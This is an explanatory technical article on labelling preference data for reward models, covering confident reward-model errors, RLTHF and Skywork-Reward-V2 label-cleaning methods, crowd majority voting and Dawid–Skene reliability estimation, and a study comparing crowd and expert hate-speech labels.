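A reward model can do worse than a coin toss only if its mistakes follow a pattern, and such patterns can also make it confident. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared reward models' choices with people's and found the largest differences for vague answers and jargon, and substantial differences for length and flattery. Expert labels can teach a model the same biases. In the clinicians' comparisons that Elhassan and colleagues analysed, the preferred answers were systematically longer. Mistakes caused by such biases can pass any margin threshold.

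Unfamiliar topics cause a similar problem, because a model can confidently apply a habit to a topic its training data didn't cover. Measuring distance from the training data, as Xu and colleagues did, helps with new topics but not with habits the model learned from that data.

The overall error rate can also be acceptable when the labels for one subject are poor. If tax questions make up 4% of the pairs, every tax label could be wrong while the overall error rate stays below 5%. Candès and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model is confident and always wrong on one group of items, and unsure but always right on another. A single confidence threshold would then send experts only the items the model had labelled correctly. Correcting the confidence separately for each group reduces the problem, and *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this idea to language models that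 judge preference pairs. For a developer, this means checking the skipped pairs separately for each subject.

Asking another model is a weak substitute for that check. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors from each of two automatic judges. Three other language models, with their verdicts combined, gave the same wrong answer in 82 cases for one judge and 73 for the other. These judges scored answers against rubrics, but models with similar tendencies could make the same mistakes on preference pairs too.

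For judges that read both answers together, a developer can use a cheaper test: run each pair in both orders and send the pair to an expert if the judge's choice changes. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) describes judges that remain highly confident even though their preference changes when the answers are swapped.

Confident mistakes do more damage when a model keeps learning from its own labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, using mathematics and logic problems, which have correct answers, rather than preferences. The model answered each problem several times, and the most common answer became the label. Training on these labels first improved the model, then rapidly made it worse. The labels had been getting less accurate before the decline, as the model learned from its mistakes and repeated them. Performance stayed stable when the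 researchers used the known correct answers to remove the wrong labels.

The program could then buy correct answers for 20% of the problems. The table shows an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics tests.

| Labels used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 36.5 |
| 20% correct answers, chosen at random, and machine labels for the rest | 35.5 |
| 20% correct answers, chosen where the model's answers varied most, and machine labels for the rest | 36.9 |
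| 20% correct answers, chosen by the researchers' method, with some machine labels and some problems dropped | 43.6 |
| Correct answers only, for all problems | 44.6 |

Buying answers to the problems where the model was most uncertain barely helped, because its confident mistakes stayed in the data. The researchers' method trains two small classifiers on the answers bought so far. One predicts which machine labels are reliable, and the method keeps those. The other predicts where a wrong label would mislead training most, and the method buys correct answers to those problems. It drops all remaining problems. In a test with a smaller model, the best setting kept machine labels for a quarter of the problems.

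For the simpler ways of choosing problems, training on the bought answers alone also worked better than adding machine labels for all the other problems. Ji and colleagues found the opposite. A likely reason is that they accepted only machine labels above a confidence threshold and made one pass through the data, while the simpler methods here accepted every machine label, however doubtful, and made two passes.

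## Correcting machine labels with a small number of human ones

A developer can let machines label every pair, then use a small number of human labels to find and correct the mistakes, instead of setting a confidence threshold. Two projects from 2025 did this. Microsoft's RLTHF came close to the accuracy of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the labels, but the researchers had first altered the human labels in a way that favours their method. Skywork-Reward-V2 used roughly 100,000 human labels to clean up 40 million existing preference pairs. Its experiments show how much the labelling procedure matters.

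### How RLTHF looks for wrong labels

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF* (short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), designed their method for companies that adapt language models for customers. Often only the customer's own specialists may see all the data, and their time is scarce. The method works in rounds:

1. A general-purpose language model labels every pair, following a short description of the task and the customer's criteria.
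2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels, then calculates the margin in favour of the answer that the language model chose. A negative margin means that the reward model contradicts a label in its own training data.
3. The developer ranks the pairs by this margin and reverses the labels at the very bottom, where the contradiction is strongest.
4. People label a batch of the next most contradicted pairs.
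5. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the machine labels that the old reward model supported. The doubtful pairs in between stay out of the training data for now.
6. The cycle repeats from the ranking step, and the last reward model labels the whole dataset.

A reward model can contradict some of its training labels because it has to give similar pairs similar margins. Suppose ten pairs look alike to the reward model, each with a careful answer and a careless one, and the language model picks the careful answer in nine of them. The reward model fits these labels best by giving the careful answer a 90% chance of being preferred, which is a margin of 2.2 over the careless one. The margin in favour of the labelled answer is then 2.2 for the nine correct labels and −2.2 for the wrong one, which puts the wrong label near the bottom of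 the ranking.

The developer sets the threshold for reversing labels by plotting the margins ranked from highest to lowest. The curve falls steeply, levels off, and falls steeply again at the end. If the first steep fall ends at a margin of 3, the developer reverses labels with margins below −3. The table shows what would then happen to four invented pairs.

| Margin in favour of the machine label | Treatment |
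|---|---|
| 5 | Keep the machine label |
| 0.5 | Hold the pair back from the next round of training |
| −2 | Ask a person, and count the answer four times |
| −4 | Reverse the machine label without asking anyone |

The method finds scattered mistakes but can make consistent ones worse. If the language model had picked the careless answer in nine of the ten pairs, the one correct label would have the negative margin, and reversing it would remove the only evidence of the problem. As a safeguard, people check a small sample of the labels that the reward model's scores support most strongly, less than 0.1% of the data, or at most 161 pairs in a dataset of 161,000. That is enough to reveal consistent errors across the whole task, but probably too few to reveal a mistake confined to one subject.

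### What the human labels added

The researchers tested RLTHF on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and on TL;DR, the dataset of Reddit summaries. With GPT-4o's labels alone, the reward model's accuracy was 74.7% on HH-RLHF and 78.8% on TL;DR. Accuracy rose to 89.6% when humans labelled 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and to 88.0% when they labelled 7% of the TL;DR pairs.

All of these human labels came from a random quarter of each dataset, where people labelled about one pair in four. Concentrating them this way worked better than spreading the same number over the whole dataset. Even 6% of HH-RLHF is about 9,700 labels. At the lawyers' effective price of $67 a pair, those labels would cost about $650,000, compared with almost $11 million for the full dataset.

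For comparison, the researchers added the same number of human labels to randomly chosen pairs and kept GPT-4o's labels for the rest. RLTHF gained 15.9 times as much accuracy per human label on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR, which implies that the random labels added only about one point on HH-RLHF and less than two on TL;DR. Such small gains are plausible because, if GPT-4o is wrong on a quarter of the pairs, human labels on a random 6% correct only 1.5% of the dataset. Even perfectly targeted labels could directly correct no more than 6%, so most of RLTHF's 15-point gain must come from what the reward model learns from the corrections.

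Choosing the right pairs was not enough to produce this gain. The table shows accuracy after five rounds when the researchers left out parts of the method. These runs started with labels from a weaker model, GPT-4o mini.

| Version of the method | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Human labels, but no repetition and no pairs held back | 75.8% | 76.0% |
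| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Without repetition and holding back, the targeted labels added about as little as random ones had. The researchers did not try random labels with repetition and holding back, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of pairs. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes another way to choose pairs, called hybrid preference routing. The method predicts how well a reward model would do with different divisions of the pairs between people and machines, then picks the best division.

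Counting each human label once gave the machine's mistakes too much weight, and counting it eight times made the reward model fit a few labels too closely. Working in rounds raised accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with buying all the human labels at once. But small batches did no better than batches twice the size, so the researchers recommend splitting the budget into about two batches. That would suit experts, who could work in two long sessions instead of waiting repeatedly for the reward model to retrain.

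Finally, the researchers used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on each set of labels. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before DPO.

| Labels used for training | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human labels, after alteration | 55.7% | 60.2% |
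| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF had a higher win rate than full human labelling. The researchers attribute this to holding back doubtful pairs. With 4,000 test prompts, chance can move each win rate by about 1.5 percentage points either way, so RLTHF's lead of about two points over the altered human labels is not conclusive.

### How the researchers altered the human labels

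The study's main limitation, described in its appendix, is that it used altered labels from public datasets instead of hiring annotators. The researchers trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label that disagreed with the model's prediction, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They then looked up labels in this altered data whenever RLTHF required a human label, and treated the altered labels as the correct answers in all the experiments.

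They did this because both datasets contain many wrong human labels, and a reward model tends to contradict those as well as the machine's mistakes. RLTHF would therefore have asked for human labels on the pairs where the recorded human choice was least reliable, then spread those errors by repeating them. The researchers considered this an unfair penalty, because people who label fewer pairs should make fewer mistakes.

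However, the alteration makes the task easier for a method that finds errors with a reward model, because every label in the reference set now agrees with the predictions of one reward model. Judgements that no reward model could predict, because people disagreed or noticed something the model cannot represent, now count as corrected errors. A new reward model that matched the altered HH-RLHF labels perfectly would match only 75% of the choices people actually made.

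The simulated annotators were also unrealistically consistent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on about 73%. Real annotators would probably agree even less on the contradicted pairs that RLTHF selects, and the method would count each of their mistakes four times.

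The 6% figure also understates how much human labelling went into the result. The reward model that altered the labels was trained on all 161,000 human choices in HH-RLHF, so every altered label that RLTHF looked up carried information from the whole dataset. A developer who had bought only 9,700 labels would not have that information.

The RLTHF paper justifies the alteration with the last two rows of the table above. Training on the altered labels raised the win rate from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF, a clear improvement. On TL;DR it rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The alteration probably did more good than harm on HH-RLHF, as judged by another language model, but the test does not show that RLTHF would reach about 90% accuracy with fresh human labels.

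The study also doesn't compare experts with a crowd. The method is meant for a customer's specialists, but both datasets contain general conversations and summaries that take no professional knowledge to judge. A specialist's label is most valuable when the language model gets a whole group of pairs wrong because it lacks some piece of knowledge, and those are the mistakes the ranking is most likely to miss.

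### Reversing a label or removing the pair

RLTHF reverses labels when preparing the human labels and again in every round. In the preparation, the Microsoft researchers followed Wang and Zheng's team, who trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF and found that the average margin was negative, contradicting the human label, for about 25% of the pairs. GPT-4 agreed with only 16.4% of the 500 most contradicted labels, so reversing those seems sensible. But GPT-4 agreed with 54.4% of the labels whose average margin was close to zero, so reversing those would do slightly more harm than good. The Microsoft researchers reversed every human label with a negative margin, even when the margin was close to zero.

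A label isn't always a mistake, even when several models and people reject it. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) scored HH-RLHF with eight public reward models, and all eight contradicted the same 7% or so of the labels. Three annotators then examined a random sample of 40 of these pairs. When most of the annotators also rejected the original label, it was a clear mistake 64% of the time. In one such case, a user who liked board games for a date asked for other ideas, and the original annotator preferred an answer that suggested board games again.

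In another 18% of those cases, both answers were harmful, false or irrelevant. In the rest, the question was subjective or people applied different standards. Reversing the label in such cases replaces one doubtful preference with another, while removing the pair avoids having to choose between them.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared the two treatments on four datasets. They looked for suspect labels using either eight reward models trained on the dataset itself or a majority vote of six public reward models. The table shows a separate reward model's scores for answers from a language model trained on each version of the data. Scores are comparable only within a column.

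| Treatment of suspect pairs | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Reversed, own reward models | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Removed, own reward models | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reversed, public reward models | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Removed, public reward models | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

Reversing labels with the dataset's own reward models, as the Microsoft researchers did, lowered the score on HH-RLHF. Removing the pairs that most of the public models contradicted gave the best score of any method in the study on every dataset. These scores came from another reward model, so they may favour data that is easy for reward models to predict. Still, removing pairs looks safer than reversing labels for a developer who has pairs to spare.

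### Gold and silver labels

The Skywork team started with 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, most of them written at least partly by language models. Adding 12 million such pairs to the training data unchecked had produced almost no improvement, so the team wanted to find the pairs with reliable labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* divides this work into two stages, and people take part only in the first.

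In the first stage, the team built up fewer than a million pairs over eight rounds. Annotators produced "gold" labels and language models produced "silver" ones. The main reward model trained on the silver labels, while the gold labels showed where it went wrong. Each round had three steps:

1. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair, they retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the reward model had picked the wrong answer, they retrieved eight. If it had picked the right one with probability $p$, they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, which is four pairs at 60% and one at 90%.
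3. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their answers into silver labels.

Unlike selection by uncertainty, this rule also targets confident mistakes, because it retrieves the maximum number of pairs whenever the reward model contradicts a person, however confident the model is. A single gold label can therefore reveal a recurring mistake and bring in eight more examples of it. However, the mistake has to appear among the gold pairs first. If no annotator had labelled a tax question, for example, the rule would not target tax questions.

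### Keeping any pair whose label the model favours

The second stage covered the tens of millions of remaining pairs. The team kept a pair without further checks if the reward model gave its existing label more than a 50% chance, meaning any positive margin. Language models relabelled the others, again with gold pairs as examples.

A 50% threshold is useful here because each pair already has a label that the reward model can agree or disagree with. With an unlabelled pair, one of the two answers would always pass. Suppose the existing labels are right on 75% of pairs, the reward model is right on 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They would agree on 65% of the pairs, and 92% of those labels would be correct. If both are biased towards long answers, they will agree on more of the wrong labels.

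The team therefore added a second filter. They trained a separate "gold" reward model on only the pairs that people had checked. They kept an existing label if the gold model agreed with it and so did either the main reward model or the language models. They also tried reversing the labels of the discarded pairs. People judged random samples of the kept and reversed pairs to test the filters.

| Reward models used as the filter | People agreed with kept labels | People agreed with reversed labels |
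|---|---|---|
| Two earlier Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Main reward model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold reward model | 84% | 88% |
| Main and gold reward models together | 86% | 92% |

With the main reward model alone, people disagreed with 22% of the kept labels. Adding the gold model reduced this to 14%. That is still a high error rate for a developer who needs dependable labels in medicine or law, though some of the disagreement will be about pairs with no clear winner.

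The second column may explain why reversing labels failed in most of Yeh and Li's tests. People agreed with only 60% of the reversals by the earlier models, but with 92% when one of the two models had learned from carefully checked human labels. In an earlier version of the project with 16 million pairs, the team ran all eight rounds of the first stage with and without human guidance. Adding the reversed pairs to the kept ones raised the reward model's average benchmark score from 79.0 to 83.0 with guidance, but only from 74.2 to 74.5 without it.

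The final reward model, which has 8 billion parameters, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks after training on 26 million kept pairs. Adding the discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average to 88.6.

### What made the human labels useful

The team repeated the first round with different kinds of checking to find out which part of the process mattered most. When language models checked the new pairs without human examples, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human checking raised it by 2.3 points, and giving the language models similar gold pairs as examples added another 0.9.

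The result for language models may be out of date, because the early rounds used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. The team later pooled the judgements of all the language models they had used, including newer ones with web search. The pooled judgements averaged 86.0 on the same seven benchmarks, about as high as the reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. They were most accurate on questions with correct answers and less accurate on matters of taste.

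In a second experiment, the same annotators checked three similar sets of pairs, using a different method for each, and the team trained a reward model on each resulting set.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No human checking | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidance for judging that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
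| Also search engines and language models, under the full procedure | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from human judgement alone could be due to chance. The full procedure produced eight times that gain. It required annotators to check factual claims with a search engine and to have a language model run any code, but they made the final decision. Language models had written the guidance for each pair, and annotators corrected it in the gold set.

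The usual set-up of a prompt, two answers and two buttons may waste much of an expert's time. However, the Skywork annotators were trained workers, not specialists in each subject. A cardiologist may need a search engine less often than they did, so the gain from tools could be smaller.

The tools also make human labels less independent of machine labels. To save time, the team had language models judge many answers to factual questions, mathematics problems and coding tasks before an annotator saw them. If annotators deferred to those judgements, the gold labels would share some of the models' mistakes, and a filter trained on those labels could not remove them.

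### How many human labels Skywork used

The paper states that fewer than 500,000 pairs went through full human checking but gives no exact count. Its description of the work suggests a much lower number. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or about 78,000 to 117,000 in total. The paper also recommends budgeting for a gold set of around 100,000 pairs, which would be about 0.4% of the 26 million pairs in the final training data.

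Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost between $0.10 and $0.70, so 100,000 of them would have cost $10,000 to $70,000. The same number from lawyers, at $67 a pair, would cost $6.7 million. A developer working in a specialist subject would have to use far fewer expert labels, and the experiments do not show how small the gold set can be before the method stops working.

You still need new human labels if you start with the finished Skywork model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter version on 291 comparisons in which people judged whether a chatbot had made good use of what it remembered about them. The reward model matched their choices 52.9% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have matched them 55.0% of the time. It scored the answer that used the memories higher in 81% of the comparisons, but people preferred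 that answer in only 45%.

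## Crowd labels: what voting repairs and what it cannot

A crowd label costs a fraction of an expert label, so a developer can buy several for the same pair and take the majority vote. Voting removes mistakes that differ from worker to worker, but not mistakes that most workers make on the same pair, which are common in specialist subjects.

### How votes add up

Suppose each worker picks the better answer with probability $p$, and one worker's mistakes are unrelated to another's. A vote of three is right if all three workers are right, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

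$$P(\text{vote is right}) = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

For workers who are right 70% of the time, this gives 0.343 + 0.441, or 78.4%. The general formula for an odd number of workers $n$ adds up every outcome in which more than half are right:

$$P(\text{vote is right}) = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

| One worker is right | Three votes | Five votes | Seven votes |
|---|---|---|---|
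| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 96.7% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 83.7% | 87.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |

Each extra pair of votes adds less than the one before. A developer can get the three-vote result more cheaply by asking two workers first and a third only if they disagree. Workers who are right 70% of the time disagree on 42% of pairs, so this averages 2.42 votes per pair instead of three. *BUOCA* (2019) extends this idea with a system that predicts how many workers an item needs. In one example, a clear tweet needs only one worker, while an ambiguous tweet needs seven.

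*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) proves that majority voting becomes as accurate as you like with enough workers, provided the average worker does better than guessing. For preference labels, the average worker has to do better than guessing on each pair. If workers usually pick the worse answer on a pair, more votes make the wrong label more likely, as the last row of the table shows.

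### Pairs that most workers get wrong

A crowd worker may have to compare two answers about a drug interaction, one fluent and well organised but with a dangerous dose, the other short and correct. A worker who can't spot the wrong dose has to judge by visible qualities such as fluency and organisation. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that annotators can easily miss one false statement among many and fall back on writing style. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that an assertive tone also distorts people's judgement of errors.

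People's accuracy can fall far below 50%. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) used questions that people in a pilot had got right less than half the time, and showed participants an AI answer to each. When that answer was wrong and came without sources or an explanation, only 21.8% of participants' answers were correct. Participants were also more confident and decided faster than when the AI was right. The majority of three independent votes at that accuracy would be right about 12% of the time. Because the researchers chose difficult questions, the result doesn't show how common such cases are.

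Even a modest share of these pairs limits how much voting can improve the labels. Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 40% of the time on the rest. Their average is still 70%, so a developer who knows only the average would expect the results in the middle column.

| Votes per pair | All pairs equally hard | A quarter of pairs mislead most workers |
|---|---|---|
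| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| 7 | 87.4% | 79.7% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.3% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | About 75.5% |

In the mixed pool, accuracy peaks at about 80% as more workers vote on each pair and then falls, because a very large vote gets almost all the easy pairs right but almost all the misleading ones wrong. Three workers would all agree on 46% of the mixed pool, and 13% of those unanimous labels would be wrong, compared with 7% if all pairs were equally hard.

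A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes the loss in general. If $\rho$ is the correlation between two voters being right, the share of correct votes among $N$ voters has variance

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

In the mixed pool, a mistake by one worker makes a mistake by the next more likely, and the correlation between their mistakes is one seventh. By this measure, seven votes are equivalent to about 3.8 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise that figure above seven.

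Hartmann's pronoun study shows the same shortfall. The majority vote of 48 people was right on 86.2% of comments. If each person had been right about 70% of the time and had erred independently, the vote would have been right on more than 99%.

### Estimating reliability without reference labels

Majority voting gives every worker the same weight. *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing* (2016) proves that this is best only when all workers are equally accurate. To weight workers properly, a developer needs to know how accurate each one is. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the workers' accuracy and the correct labels together, using only the votes, so the developer doesn't need to know any correct labels beforehand.

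Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each label the same 100 pairs. All three agree on 39 pairs. Ana is outvoted on 15, Ben on 19 and Cara on 27. The method then works as follows:

1. Treat the majority choice as correct for now. Ana matches it on 85 pairs, Ben on 81 and Cara on 73, so their estimated accuracies are 85%, 81% and 73%.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each label is to be right. A vote from a worker with accuracy $p$ multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by $p/(1-p)$, which is 5.7 for Ana, 4.3 for Ben and 2.7 for Cara. When Ben and Cara outvote Ana, the odds in their favour are 4.3 × 2.7 / 5.7, or about 2 to 1. That gives Ana a 33% chance of being right.
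3. Estimate the accuracies again, giving partial credit. On each of those 15 pairs, Ana now gets 0.33 of a correct answer, and Ben and Cara get 0.67 each.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

| Stage | Ana | Ben | Cara | Chance that Ana is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 85% | 81% | 73% | 33% |
| After one update | 82.5% | 76.9% | 66.0% | 42% |
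| After five updates | 82.5% | 74.4% | 61.3% | 51% |
| Final | 90% | 70% | 60% | 72% |

Ana ends up with the highest estimated accuracy because she agrees with Ben on 66 pairs and with Cara on 58, while Ben and Cara agree with each other on only 54. If mistakes are independent, the worker who agrees most with the others is probably the most accurate. Under the final estimates, the majority labels are right on about 83 pairs. Following Ana on the 15 pairs where she is outvoted raises that to 90.

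The full Dawid–Skene model also gives each worker a separate error rate for each correct label. This matters if, say, a worker often misses a disease but rarely reports one that isn't there. For preference pairs shown in random order, one accuracy per worker is usually enough.

Now suppose Ben and Cara both tend to choose the longer answer. They agree with each other on 90 pairs, and each agrees with Ana on 60. The method estimates that Ben and Cara are right 95% of the time and Ana 61%. The estimates would be the same even if Ana were a specialist who was right on every pair and the other two were each right on only 60, because a method that uses only the votes cannot distinguish a shared bias from skill.

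A second gap in the evidence is that the votes in the original example would fit equally well if Ana, Ben and Cara were right on 10%, 30% and 40% of pairs and every label were reversed. Starting from the majority vote resolves this ambiguity by assuming that workers are mostly right, which is uncertain on a specialist subject.

Some labels from outside the crowd can show which workers are usually wrong. In *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison*, Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi (2018) simulated crowds with a growing share of workers who were wrong more than 65% of the time. Majority voting, Dawid–Skene and three other methods all became much less accurate once there were too many such workers. In Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi's method, experts label a small random sample, and each worker is weighted by the results. One version reverses the votes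 of workers who are consistently wrong, since a worker who is wrong on 90% of pairs is as informative as one who is right on 90%.

### Crowd methods tried on preferences

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied weighted voting to preference learning. They simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 people, whose error rates were mostly between 15% and 40%, comparing clips of simulated robots moving. Like Dawid–Skene, their method infers each person's reliability from how the votes vary together. In most cases, the robots learned better from the weighted labels than from majority votes or any one person's labels, especially when error rates differed widely.

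The method assumes that labellers make mistakes independently and that most of them share the same goal, and the main simulations met both conditions. It can also detect a minority who consistently disagree with everyone else. In a specialist subject, that minority might be the only people who understand the question, and the votes alone would not show whether they are.

A crowd can also be combined with selection by uncertainty. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) had simulated trainers mark as right or wrong only the actions a program was most uncertain about. The method also estimated each trainer's reliability. The tasks included three games and the control of blood sugar in simulated diabetes patients, and the program learned faster in most of them.

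However, the method gives each trainer a single reliability for all actions. Real workers are probably least reliable on hard cases, and uncertainty-based selection would give them more of these cases.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use the choices of ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers to their own question and click the better one. Each question is different, so there are no votes to compare. Cai and Li instead take the two answers from models of unequal strength. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer with probability $\mu$, a user with attentiveness $\eta$ chooses it with probability

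$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If $\mu$ is 70%, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model 70% of the time, while someone clicking at random picks it 50% of the time. Over 25 choices, the attentive user would pick it about 17 or 18 times and the random clicker 12 or 13. Chance can easily move either count by two or three, so the method needs a fairly long history for each user. It estimates attentiveness by alternating between two steps, much as Dawid–Skene does, and trains only on labels from attentive users. Cai and Li report that this filtering improves the trained model.

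The clicks alone cannot determine both a user's attentiveness and $\mu$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with $\mu$ at 60%, or barely attentive with $\mu$ at 100%. Cai and Li suggest estimating $\mu$ separately from a few tens of pairs labelled by engineers or language experts.

They argue that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. That is convincing for a request to rewrite an email, but someone who asks about a drug interaction usually doesn't know the answer. The filter would not catch this problem. If the stronger model also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one will look very attentive.

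### Another vote or a new pair

A developer who can afford 3,000 crowd votes could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. If workers are right 70% of the time, single labels are 70% accurate and majority votes of three are 78.4% accurate. As a rough guide, a label with accuracy $q$ and random errors is worth $(2q-1)^2$ of a perfect label. By that measure, the 3,000 single labels are worth about 480 perfect ones and the 1,000 majority votes about 320.

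*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) reaches the same conclusion through theory and experiments, for cases where examples are cheap and worker quality is above a threshold. Training partly replaces voting because random errors average out over many similar pairs.

A third option is to label everything once and spend the rest of the budget relabelling the ones that look wrong. In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a model trained on the single labels picked out the suspicious ones, and workers labelled those again. At the same total cost, this did as well as or better than spending everything on single labels or on triple votes.

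*ActiveLab* (2023) scores labelled and unlabelled examples on the same scale to decide, item by item, whether to relabel an old example or label a new one. An old example becomes a candidate for another label when the model confidently disagrees with the only label it has. For preference pairs in a specialist subject, the second label should come from an expert. If crowd workers are right on only 40% of such pairs, asking two more workers and taking the majority vote lowers the chance of a correct label to 35.2%.

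Anthropic chose volume when it collected HH-RLHF in 2022 (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The team checked samples of workers' writing rather than the quality of their labels, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. It hoped that diverse data and "the 'wisdom of the crowd'" would give about as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. At an early stage, though, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data, so the crowd was smaller than the phrase suggests.

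The results support half of that hope. On about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed slightly more often with the largest reward model than with the workers whose labels had trained it. One would expect this if training averaged out some of the workers' random mistakes.

Voting cannot correct mistakes that most workers share. Bai and colleagues told workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts, and workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. On a separate test, the reward model scored a polished but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections well above an honest "I don't know". Bai and colleagues suggest that this example, which they wrote themselves, was too unlike the training data. But workers who reward answers that only look well sourced would push a reward model in the same direction.

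### A crowd that agreed with an expert

The best recent evidence for voting comes from a study of hate speech labelling. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) asked six crowd workers whether German TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. At least three workers labelled each of 1,200 comments. An expert then labelled 120 of these without seeing the crowd's answers, and agreed with the majority label on 88.3% of them.

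Kappa allows for agreement by chance, which is high here because most comments are not hostile:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

The expert called 30% of the comments hostile, and the crowd majority called 31.7% hostile. Two judges choosing at random at those rates would agree on 57.3% of comments (0.30 × 0.317 + 0.70 × 0.683). Kappa is therefore (0.883 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573), or 0.73.

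The expert's average kappa with individual workers was 0.65, while the workers' average kappa with each other was 0.47. This gap would appear if the expert were always right and the workers made independent mistakes, which voting can correct. Each worker would then disagree with the expert only when that worker was wrong, but two workers could disagree when either was wrong.

Raw agreement differs less, at 84.6% with the expert and 80.0% between workers. Part of the gap in kappa is because the expert's sample contained more hostile comments, which lowers chance agreement. If workers each matched a perfect expert 84.6% of the time and made mistakes independently, they would agree with one another on only about 74% of comments (0.846² + 0.154²). They agreed on 80.0%, so several workers probably made the same mistake on some comments.

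Split votes were a useful sign that the expert might disagree with the crowd. The expert agreed with 96.3% of the unanimous labels but only 71.8% of those with split votes. Having an expert relabel only the split votes, a third of the sample, would have found 11 of the 14 disagreements.

The wording of the task also mattered. In an early trial, ten workers answered one overall question, and their kappa was 0.18. When the researchers instead asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively, a new group's kappa averaged 0.49. A clearer question can fix confusion that would remain if the researchers only collected more votes.

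The study also tested four rules, including BALD, that select comments by uncertainty or variety. None reliably produced a better classifier than random selection, with either human or machine labels. A language model had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, which may have left less room for these rules to help.

Classifiers trained on 24,774 labels from GPT-5.2 beat those trained on 3,800 human labels in three of four cases, at about a tenth of the cost. But each human label came from a single worker, so the comparison does not show whether machine labels would also beat labels decided by a vote among several workers.

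None of this shows that a crowd could replace experts in judging medical or legal answers. Anyone who reads German well can see what a comment says about immigrants, and the expert's main advantage was applying the definition more consistently. When workers compare two treatment plans, the deciding fact may not appear in either one. Workers who don't know it can all agree and be wrong, so split votes would no longer show where the errors are.

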